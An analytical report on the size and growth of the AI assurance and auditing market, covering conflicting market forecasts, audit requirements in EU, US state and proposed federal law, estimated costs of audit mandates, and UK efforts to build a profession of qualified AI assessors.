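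A bigger mistake is to confuse security for AI with security products that use AI. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects the market for securing AI to grow from $3 billion in 2026 to $16 billion by 2030, and the market for "AI-amplified" security products to grow from $49 billion to $204 billion. Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* (2026) puts "AI security" at $60 billion by 2030. Its description of that market mentions automation, so the figure probably includes some of both. A start-up that protects chatbots from attack would overstate its market nearly thirteenfold if it told investors $204 billion instead of $16 billion.

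Juniper's wider definition explains less of the gap than one might expect. Forrester's growth rate implies a market of about $3.3 billion in 2024. Juniper's market would also have been about $3.3 billion that year if it grew at a constant rate from 2023, even though Juniper counts far more kinds of product. From 2024 to 2030, Forrester's market grows nearly fivefold and Juniper's more than eightyfold. If Juniper's market instead grew by 30% a year from 2023, it would reach only $10 billion by 2030.

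The extra categories therefore matter mainly because Juniper expects them to grow so fast, and a reader can't test that expectation by adjusting the definitions.

Forecasters disagree about the market's current size. Dell'Oro Group forecasts that the market for AI systems security will grow from "virtually zero" to nearly $8 billion by 2030, according to ISE Magazine. Gartner puts spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and expects the market to be almost as large in 2028 as Dell'Oro expects in 2030. Dell'Oro's market includes nearly 60 vendors, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two forecasters classify features that companies add to existing security products.

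### Juniper's forecast against all AI software

Forrester expects its $15.8 billion to be 7% of all spending on AI software in 2030. The total is then

$15.8 billion / 0.07 = $226 billion

Juniper's forecast for assurance technology alone is $276 billion, 22% more than the software forecast. But Juniper also counts hardware, such as tamper-proof enclosures for chips, and services, such as audits. The two forecasts are compatible if hardware and services make up enough of Juniper's total. If both covered only software, they couldn't both be right, because assurance would be larger than the market it is part of.

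Nearly all of Juniper's market would have to be hardware and services for its software part to match the 7% of AI software spending that Forrester allots to governance. If half of the market were software, that half would come to $138 billion, or 61% of world spending on AI software. If a quarter were software, the share would still be 31%. Reducing it to 7% would leave $260 billion for hardware and services. But most of the examples that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways give for Juniper's categories, including tools for examining a model's workings and identity tags for AI agents, look like software.

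Forrester's total could be too low, because its forecast starts from 2024 and spending on AI may since have grown faster than it expected. ISE Magazine's figure of $400 billion for business spending on AI in 2030 covers a broader category, but Juniper's market would still equal 69% of it. AI software spending would have to reach almost $2 trillion for half of Juniper's market to be a more ordinary 7% of it.

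Given this check, anyone who uses Juniper's $276 billion figure in a business plan or policy paper should say which hardware and services would make up most of it, and who would buy them. The check doesn't prove that Juniper is wrong.

### The British market against the British AI sector

The same kind of check for Britain is more reassuring, but it may compare figures from different years. The £1.01 billion of GVA from AI assurance is 8.6% of the UK government's £11.8 billion figure for the whole AI sector in 2024, which seems reasonable. The contract dates in Contracts Finder suggest that the assurance estimate rests on data from 2023 or earlier, when the AI sector was much smaller.

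| Year of the AI sector figures | Sector GVA | £1.01 billion as a share | Sector jobs | 12,572 assurance jobs as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.7 billion | 27% | 50,040 | 25% |
| 2023 | £5.8 billion | 17% | 64,539 | 19% |
| 2024 | £11.8 billion | 8.6% | 86,139 | 15% |

The 2023 row is probably the fairest comparison. It suggests that assurance was equivalent to about a sixth of the AI sector's output and nearly a fifth of its jobs, which is a lot for a service that many businesses know little about.

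The two studies also count different companies. The AI sector study leaves out businesses that only use AI made by others, while the assurance study includes 33 in-house adopters. A consultancy that reviews its clients' AI but sells no AI product could be in the assurance study but not the sector study. The £1.01 billion is therefore not a subset of the £11.8 billion, and the 8.6% compares their sizes rather than giving a market share.

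Counting only specialists avoids having to decide how much of a large firm's work to include, but the result is even odder. The 84 specialist assurance firms average about £4.3 million of GVA. In 2023 Britain had 2,204 dedicated AI companies with a combined GVA of £1.2 billion, or about £0.54 million each. The average assurance specialist would then have eight times the GVA of the average dedicated AI company, in a sector that includes Google DeepMind. A few big firms in the assurance list could explain this. If they don't, the estimate for specialists is too high or the two studies measure value differently.

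The number of companies gives some support to the idea of a large market. The sector study used a language model to label companies from their web pages and tagged 15% of the 5,862 AI companies, or about 880, with "ai assurance". That is more than the 524 in the assurance study. But the tag shows only that a company's web material mentions such work, and according to the sector study, some of the growth in AI revenue comes from businesses relabelling what they already did.

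GII Korea estimates the US market for AI TRiSM at about $665 million. British AI assurance has a GVA of roughly $1.3 billion, about twice as much, although the American economy is many times larger. DSIT reports that Britain's assurance market is bigger than America's relative to the size of the economy, but presumably does not mean that it is twice as big in absolute terms. More likely, the British count is broader and includes consulting and developers' own testing, which a forecast of software and related services mostly leaves out.

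Dividing the older £1.01 billion figure for British AI assurance by a newer total from the government's AI sector series, which now runs to 2025, could wrongly suggest that assurance's share of the sector is falling. The figure is also easy to mistake for revenue. It is GVA, but DSIT's executive summary says only that the 524 firms are "generating an estimated £1.01 billion", and *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, repeated it as revenue. The firms' revenue is probably much higher.

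### What people have actually paid

Sales to customers are the best evidence of demand. Investments and acquisitions are easier to find, but they measure what investors expect customers to buy later.

DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to Juniper Ventures' second fund. According to DNV, the fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs. Alien Labs builds systems for verifying the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs builds private AI environments for sensitive data. All three would count as investments in AI assurance, but only Apollo assesses other organisations' models.

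Grand View Research's example of growing demand has a similar problem. The firm cites an $11 million funding round in June 2023 by Resistant AI, which protects financial institutions from fraud and money laundering. The funding may reflect demand for AI that detects financial crime more than demand for checks on AI.

Acquisitions can change market figures without changing the work. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways mention that Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. After such a purchase, the same people may do the same tests, but a count of specialist firms falls by one and the acquired firm's revenue moves to a large consultancy. Gartner expects cybersecurity companies to buy more of the start-ups that secure AI applications and control how staff use AI. Some of those start-ups will disappear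 from lists of specialists, which needn't mean the market is shrinking.

The UK government's DSIT separately counted firms that provide cybersecurity for AI and found 14 specialists, half of which had raised outside investment between 2019 and 2024. That is far fewer than the 84 assurance specialists, which shows how much the apparent size of a young market can depend on which services are counted.

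These deals are examples and don't add up to a market total, but they show that investors are willing to back assessors as well as software companies. Apollo, which also assesses OpenAI's models, has another interest to disclose once it takes venture capital, because its investors need it to grow.

### Company software and the assessment of general-purpose models

Most of the spending in these forecasts would go on software that helps companies use AI safely. A gateway, for example, sits between a company's programs and the AI models they call, and can block a request that contains customer data. Usage-control software shows a company which AI tools its employees are using. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters might want both, but neither would show whether that model could help somebody plan an attack.

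The companies that Grand View Research profiles support the same conclusion. They include IBM, SAP, ServiceNow, AT&T and Moody's Analytics, which mostly sell software, data and communications to businesses. Software and other "solutions" made up about 70% of the $2.34 billion market in 2024. Services of every kind, including installation and advice, made up about 30%, or roughly $700 million.

Spending on outside assessment of general-purpose models is far smaller, and much of it never appears as sales. METR charged no fee for its assessment of Anthropic, so one of the most closely read assessments of 2026 added nothing to the market's revenue. Governments and the non-profits' donors cover the costs.

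If the non-profits and government-backed institutes have 300 dedicated staff, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred, and each person costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the total is roughly $90 million a year. The cost per person is an assumption, and heavy use of computing could raise it considerably. An estimate based on audit prices is lower. If ten leading developers each paid $1 million a year for a level 2 audit, they would spend $10 million in total, and if each paid $5 million for a more thorough audit, they would spend $50 million.

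Gartner expects the market for securing AI to grow by about $1.9 billion between 2026 and 2027, more than 20 times the $90 million. Spending on model assessment could therefore double or disappear without much changing a forecast for the wider market.

The two kinds of work overlap. Companies that protect AI applications also develop automated attacks that assessors of general-purpose models can use. A larger industry would also train more people who could move into specialist testing. But a policymaker who wants more scrutiny of the most capable models can't assume that growth in compliance software will pay for it.

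Vendors of that software can also argue that it is better than an audit. In Gartner's 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at governing AI. The platforms may have helped, but organisations that already take governance seriously are also more likely to buy one. Gartner adds that "point-in-time audits are simply not enough", which is true of products that change every week. However, continuous monitoring can detect only the problems that someone has configured it to detect.

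### What British business leaders know about assurance

A forecast of fast growth assumes that many organisations will start buying something they don't buy now. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) gives some idea of how ready British businesses are to do so. Houghton and King surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries online, and interviewed 30 leaders in finance, recruitment and self-driving vehicles. DSIT's market report takes its familiarity figures from the survey.

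Nearly everyone knew of risk assessment (98%) and compliance audits (94%). Far fewer knew of conformity assessment (61%) or model cards (37%), which are short documents describing a model and its limits. The two most familiar terms are also ordinary business terms. A factory manager who has done a fire-risk assessment could truthfully say they know what a risk assessment is without having assessed an AI system, so the 98% is weak evidence of demand for AI assurance.

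Only 10% of those asked preferred the name "AI assurance" for this work, while 30% preferred "AI governance". One interviewee at a bank called "AI assurance" "too woolly" and preferred "risk management". A market survey that asks about assurance budgets could therefore miss a bank that pays for the same tests out of its risk-management budget. A forecast for AI governance software might count some of the spending that the survey missed.

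The survey's best evidence of a possible need is that only 44% of leaders whose organisations already used AI were comfortable demonstrating compliance with British regulations, although 86% expected to keep using it. The reasons included a poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%) and of assurance techniques (50%).

Some of these organisations may become customers. Others may need a lawyer or clearer guidance from a regulator, and some may do nothing unless a law or a large customer makes them. Houghton and King asked about terms and understanding, not budgets or purchases, so their results can't support a particular figure for future sales. In January 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by Knack, Shute and Ashurst, still found that several factors were limiting the supply of AI assurance and the demand for it.

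Customers' reasons for buying assurance also affect what they buy. DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most current customers want to protect their reputations. A company with that aim may be satisfied with a certificate to show clients, even if it would learn more from a test of the product. The market could then grow quickly without producing much new evidence about whether AI systems work.

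### Who gains from a large forecast

Nearly everyone who publishes a figure for this market has some interest in its growth. Juniper invests only in AI assurance and published its forecast in the year it launched its first fund. DNV sells assurance and has invested in Juniper's second fund. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use the forecast to argue for £50 million of public money for prizes and similar incentives. Research firms sell the full reports behind their headline figures, often to companies that want to show investors a large market.

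The UK government both supplies figures on the industry and promotes it. DSIT commissioned the £1.01 billion estimate and published it with a plan to increase the market's growth. The government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* mentions plans to "corner a new AI trust industry". Measuring success by the size of that industry could favour the wrong work, because £1 million of GVA from writing AI policies counts as much as £1 million from testing models.

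A forecaster's interest in a market doesn't show that its forecast is wrong, or how large an error would be or in which direction. People with an interest in a market often know it best, and Juniper presumably sees start-ups' sales figures that an academic would not. Gartner also sells research, and its forecast for governance platforms is the lowest in the table. The $276 billion forecast is doubtful because of the growth it requires and its size relative to all spending on AI software. Both problems would remain if the forecaster had no interest in the market.

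Readers should accept less without seeing the workings when a forecaster has an interest in the result. A forecaster has to decide which products to include, how much of a consultancy's income to count and how fast an untested technology will sell. One who hopes for a large market may choose the higher option each time without being dishonest. An investment firm that calculated a disappointing figure for its own field would also have little reason to publish it, so published forecasts may be too high on average even if each is sincere.

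DNV's investment doesn't independently confirm Juniper's forecast, because a fund can do well if a few of its companies succeed in a market a tenth of the size Juniper predicts. A forecaster's record would be better evidence. Anyone thinking of buying one of these reports can ask the research firm for its forecast from three years ago and compare it with what the firm now believes the market was worth.

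## Laws and public contracts that create demand

Market forecasts assume that many organisations will start paying for assessments they don't buy now. A law can require an assessment, and a large customer can refuse to sign a contract without one. How much work a rule creates for outside assessors depends on which organisations it covers, who may do the assessment, how often it must be repeated, and what happens to a company that fails the assessment or never has one.

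New York City's hiring law specifies who must do the audit and how often, but it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers them, and its fines are low.

### Publishing a plan or paying for an audit

Laws on the most capable models usually begin by requiring developers to publish a safety plan. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around such plans. The plans create little work for outsiders, because a developer's own staff can write them.

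If a developer pays a consultant $200,000 to help write its plan and then updates it without help, the duty to publish creates $200,000 of outside work over five years. If the law also requires an annual audit, and each audit costs $600,000, the top of the estimated range for level 1, the developer spends another $3 million over the same period. A new audit is needed each year because last year's report can't show whether staff followed the plan this year.

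The auditor still needs the plan as a standard for the audit, but a company that writes its own requirements can make them easy to meet. If a plan promises one day of cybersecurity testing before each release and the company does it, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires more than a plan but lets developers do most of the work themselves, including the testing. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, attack them to find faults, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever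 is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The second exception keeps the code workable when evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens the demand that might have drawn more firms into the field.

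The Act's rules for "high-risk" applications, such as hiring tools, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The date matters less to third-party assessors than one might expect. The maker of a hiring tool can generally check its own compliance, so the rules will create work for its staff and perhaps for consultants, but they won't require an outside test. A fracture detector usually needs an outside body's approval, but European medical device law already required that. The Act adds to that existing review, and the extra fee will probably be smaller than the price of a new review.

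### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing it. A company could comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

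Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law covers developers of the most capable models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls.

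As written, the requirements give the auditor fairly good access. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but it can impose security and confidentiality rules. The public gets a redacted report.

The main weakness is that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An Illinois audit could therefore expose a developer that skipped its promised tests, but it needn't assess whether those tests were good enough.

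The fines are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The maximum first fine is about the price of a level 2 audit, so a developer that skipped its first audit might lose no more than it saved. Compliance therefore depends partly on companies wanting to avoid a public fight with the attorney general.

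The audit requirement also starts late. If the time horizons of leading models keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, they will grow about twelvefold before January 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire and agree on methods, but the models they examine will be far more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord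 suggests that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The original accord had no dates, but in early December the White House announced deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors could therefore start work a month before there are standards to check the company against. This may be useful if they can influence the standards, although an auditor who helps write a standard is then partly judging its own work.

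The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside assessors, so the December 31 deadline may bring more new business from the other four companies. The accord is likely to increase demand for auditors quickly, but it doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be, and the only penalty for a poor one is embarrassment.

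### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals from members of Congress would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how they divide the work between government and private assessors.

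| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who assesses the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| The government's role | Oversees the system and can block a dangerous model; sets no binding safety standards | Must approve an advanced model before release | Sets safety standards, tests models and can block release |
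| Likely effect on private assessors | Regular paid work | Regular paid work tied to each release | Little compulsory work; may lose staff to government |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. It would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally, as well as before release.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of assessment. A "large" developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. These organisations would report at least every six months, and their work would include models that the developer uses only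 internally.

A company counts as very large if, over three years, it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion developing AI. The lower category starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, so these details may change.

Under the July text, the developer would still choose and pay its compliance auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. The text sensibly requires a verification organisation to describe any important limits on what it could see. The penalties are also much stronger than in Illinois. A developer that violated the section requiring compliance audits could owe up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for being 30 days late.

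The text defines an acceptable level of risk, which the companies' frameworks mostly fail to do. Under this definition, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass if assessors expected $50 billion in benefits. Assessors can't measure the risk or the benefits well, and developers will usually be optimistic about the benefits. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit.

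Licensing could slow the whole system down. If the bill had become law at the start of 2027, the regulator would have had until about the end of June to write its licensing rules. The duty to hire a verification organisation would begin a year after the regulator licensed one with room for clients, and would never begin if none qualified. If the regulator first licensed such an organisation at the end of 2027, very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one.

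*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July text gives nearly all of this work to a new under secretary of commerce but creates that official's office in a single line of the definitions.

### Private assessors or the government?

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers without writing one test method into law. Verifiers could then improve their methods as models change. The July text would also let the regulator revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved were later found to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would reward verifiers for reporting problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault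 to protect themselves, which would make it hard for a regulator to find the serious ones.

Competition among assessors makes less sense when they have few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. A government assessor doesn't depend on developers for contracts, but it does need staff. The paper also warns that a rule requiring approval before release is effective only if the government can keep up with the releases.

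An earlier draft from June shows what keeping up might cost. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, that would pay for about 330 people, roughly as many as now work on dedicated safety evaluation across all the non-profits and government-backed institutes. Unless the government also allowed time to train people, it would mostly be hiring them away from METR and Apollo Research.

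In a mixed system, private firms could do routine compliance audits while government staff test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, such as biological weapons. Officials could repeat a sample of the firms' tests to see how often the firms miss something.

The bills' treatment of state law could also affect demand for audits. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so a developer might have to satisfy both Illinois and federal law. Unless each government agreed to accept the other's report, two audits of the same records would double the auditors' income but provide little extra information.

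### What an audit mandate would be worth

A rough estimate of the spending needs only four inputs.

yearly spending = (developers audited × price of an audit) + (developers under continuous assessment × yearly price)

The calculation below assumes a law like the July FRONTIER text. The low and middle audit prices are based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates for levels 1 and 2. Continuous assessment is priced at two level 2 audits in the low case and one level 3 audit in the middle case. The high case includes a team of 50 at each developer, at $300,000 per person. The numbers of developers are guesses around the Institute for Security and Technology's figure of five.

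| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a yearly compliance audit | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Price of each audit | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Developers that need continuous assessment | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Yearly price of continuous assessment | $2 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| **Total yearly spending** | **$10.5 million** | **$33 million** | **$144 million** |

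A law that required only the compliance audits, as Illinois's does, would create $2.5 million to $24 million of work on the same assumptions. Continuous assessment accounts for at least three-quarters of the full estimate in every case, so a more accurate price for it would improve the estimate most. The estimate leaves out the developers' own staff time, the regulator's budget and the cost of fixing problems that auditors find.

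These sums are very small compared with the market forecasts. The middle case is about 1% of the $2.8 billion that Gartner expects organisations to spend on securing AI in 2026. It is about one eight-thousandth of the $276 billion that Juniper forecasts for 2030, and the high case is about one two-thousandth. Laws that require audits of the leading developers would therefore not create a market of the size Juniper forecasts, though other kinds of law might.

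The same sums would be large relative to the number of people who do this work. At $300,000 each, $33 million would pay for 110 specialists and $144 million for 480, which is probably more than the whole field employs today. A mandate that looks trivial to an investor could therefore exhaust the supply of qualified assessors within a year.

The largest developers could easily afford the assessments. A company just above the threshold for "very large" would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on developing AI. In the middle case, it would pay $6 million for both kinds of assessment, less than 0.2% of that spending. But a company at the bottom of the "large" category might have annual revenue of only $17 million, and a $1 million audit would cost 6% of that revenue.

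Laws on applications could create much more spending, because there are so many applications. If 10,000 organisations each had to buy a $50,000 annual test of a hiring tool or a medical product, they would spend $500 million a year, or 15 times the middle estimate. Most of that money would go to testing firms that know hiring or medicine, not to assessors of general-purpose models.

### Governments as customers

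A government can also create demand without passing a law, by making an assessment a condition of the contracts it awards. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for the most capable models, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Karner and colleagues examined how such conditions work in British defence, national security and policing, drawing on published guidance and 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025.

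These organisations have strong reasons to want assurance. A mistake could cause a miscarriage of justice or kill somebody, and they want to know whether suppliers' claims are true. Some pay outsiders for it. The police had the National Physical Laboratory test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. QinetiQ, a defence company, tests and evaluates military equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites.

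Organisations with a strong need for assurance don't always buy it from outside suppliers. One British intelligence organisation does most of its own reviews and buys outside tools only for certain specialised tests. It built its own staff when there were few suppliers, and now has little reason to change. Defence has fewer AI specialists, and several interviewees there called outside help "critical".

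Karner and colleagues found several obstacles between wanting an assessment and buying one.

- Buyers can't tell which suppliers are good, because there is no certification to guide them, so they often adapt their own processes.
- Much of the work is secret. Police forces can't describe their needs to the whole market and tend to return to the same few companies that already have clearance.
- Some buyers assume that anything the government has bought must already have been through assurance.
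- Suppliers hesitate to develop a service for a customer that may never get past a pilot. A small firm may also be unable to keep the rights to a tool it builds.
- Procurement is slow. One interviewee warned that buying models the way the military buys tanks would produce "one model a decade".

Much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence won't arrive until 2027, so suppliers may wait some time for orders. The interviews are good evidence of why purchases stall, but they include no spending figures and can't show how large the market would be without these obstacles. Defence is also an unusual customer because it can't always tell suppliers what a system is for, whereas a hospital usually can, even though it has to protect patients' data.

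One official suggested that the government set the criteria and pass marks, that suppliers pay for assurance against them, and that the government then check the result itself or hire a third party to do so. The buyer would know what a pass meant, and suppliers would know what evidence to prepare. Other public bodies could copy this arrangement.

A hospital could write much of this into an ordinary contract. It could require a test on its own patients' scans, choose the tester itself, and hold back part of the price until the software stayed within an agreed miss rate for each part of the body. It could also require a new test after every major update. A buyer that chooses the tester avoids one of the main weaknesses of the American audit rules, under which the developer chooses. These terms work only for a customer large enough to insist on them. A single hospital can't make a leading developer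 open its general-purpose model to an auditor, but a national health service might be able to.

### Should the law require assessments before the methods are ready?

Supporters of an early mandate can point out that the methods won't improve much without access and money. A law could give outside assessors a right to see company records and a steady income, and hundreds of reports would gradually show which findings held up.

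An auditor who arrives after an incident can't recover a discussion that nobody wrote down. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and somebody truly independent verifies them.

Part of an audit also needs no new science. An auditor can find out from documents and interviews whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether managers overruled the safety team. Financial auditors have done similar work for decades. Such an audit could expose bad practice even if the tests themselves are poor.

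Opponents fear that the law would preserve the tests that exist when it passes. The four-fifths rule for hiring has lasted since 1978, and a legal pass mark on a cybersecurity benchmark could last just as long, even after every new model could pass it. The pass mark would give developers good reason to train for the benchmark and assessors less reason to invent a better one. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

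The FRONTIER text doesn't name a test, but it has a similar problem. Before licensing a verifier, the regulator must find that every part of the verifier's plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection against catastrophe. No current method can support that finding, so the regulator would have to either license nobody or officially approve methods that don't meet the standard.

A weak audit could do more harm than it prevents if it makes customers too confident in the models that pass. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous, and audits identify five of them, which the regulator blocks. That halves the danger, but if passing the audit leads customers to use the other 95 more than twice as much for risky work, they will be more exposed to dangerous models than they were before.

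Lawmakers can decide on each part of an assessment separately, because both sides are right about different parts. There is a good case for requiring record-keeping, access, incident reporting and yearly checks on whether a company followed its own plan now. Auditors already have the skills for that work, and it costs the largest developers very little. A law could also require developers to pay for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, and require the testers to report how hard they tried and what they couldn't see.

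It is too early for a law to certify models as safe based on those tests. A regulator could still delay a release because of a bad result, without telling the public that every model it didn't delay is safe.

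## Building a supply of competent assessors

Even a modest audit law could take up all the time of the few hundred specialists who now test the most capable models. Governments therefore need more assessors, and buyers need a way to judge their competence. British firms already struggle to hire. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied the problem for the UK government's 2025 roadmap, found that firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. When the roadmap came out, no organisation issuing certificates in AI assurance was accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. This leaves buyers, such as a hospital that wants its fracture detector tested, with little to go on except an assessor's reputation.

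### Three routes in the British roadmap

The UK government considered qualifying the individuals who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It left out certificates for AI products.

The government decided to start with individual assessors, mostly for practical reasons. BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council had shown how to set standards for a new profession. Qualified staff would help a small firm win customers, and a recognised qualification would give people a reason to pay for training. The government expects to begin with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. It thought it was too early to create a regulated profession, because nobody had settled which skills the job needs or how to separate it from data science and cybersecurity.

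A process certificate would cover one procedure, such as a bias audit, and confirm that a firm carries it out consistently. The government worried about the cost to small firms. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided it isn't worth the money. Assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client, and a firm that improved a certified method might have to get it certified again.

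Accreditation would cover the whole firm. But assurance firms do such different work that one set of requirements would probably not fit them all, and few standards exist to accredit them against. UKAS was running a pilot for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management. For other assurance firms, the government thought the most feasible step was to certify the firm's own management system. Like a 42001 certificate, this would not show whether the firm's tests are any good.

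The government concluded that the market was "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of certified processes or accredited firms. That conclusion is persuasive for the market as a whole but less so for its narrower services. In October 2026, Singapore began accrediting firms that test AI applications, and a British scheme could have started with an equally specific service.

Starting with individuals has its own weakness, since one person can rarely do the whole job. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* points out that even an audit of a company's AI management takes technical, legal, ethical and industry knowledge that one auditor seldom has. A register of individuals could list a good lawyer and a good programmer without showing buyers which firm has both.

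### Progress since the roadmap

The government announced its consortium, led by BCS, in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. The other core members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks include a framework of skills and competencies, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and a list of the information that different kinds of assessor need from their clients.

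The framework therefore isn't due until about the middle of 2027. In September 2026, BCS deputy president Emma Logan was still describing the consortium's job as helping to "build some of the foundations for this emerging profession" (O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Logan also reported a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. BCS would be an obvious provider, and BSI already sells AI testing, so several of the bodies designing the profession may earn money from it, though they also know the most about running such schemes. The consortium could reduce this conflict of interest by letting other organisations award the qualification.

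Funding has moved faster than the framework, though it may not have gone to the people who expected it. The roadmap set out plans for an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round open for applications in spring 2026. In January the government announced a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which NPL calls a "cornerstone" of the fund. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The department awarded it without competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

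If the whole contract comes out of the fund, it will take 95% of the money and leave about £500,000 for everyone else, including any start-ups that have been preparing bids. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated in July, mentions support for pilots and prototypes but lists no awards.

The centre could still do a lot for start-ups. It is supposed to develop new tests, study good practice and help firms check that their own products work. Measurement scientists are well placed to find out how closely two assessors agree and how often a test is wrong, which hardly anyone in AI assurance knows. But the contract's published targets are undemanding, and NPL could meet all of them without producing a test that anybody uses. They include at least three research outputs a year, three events a year and three collaborative projects or industry engagements in total.

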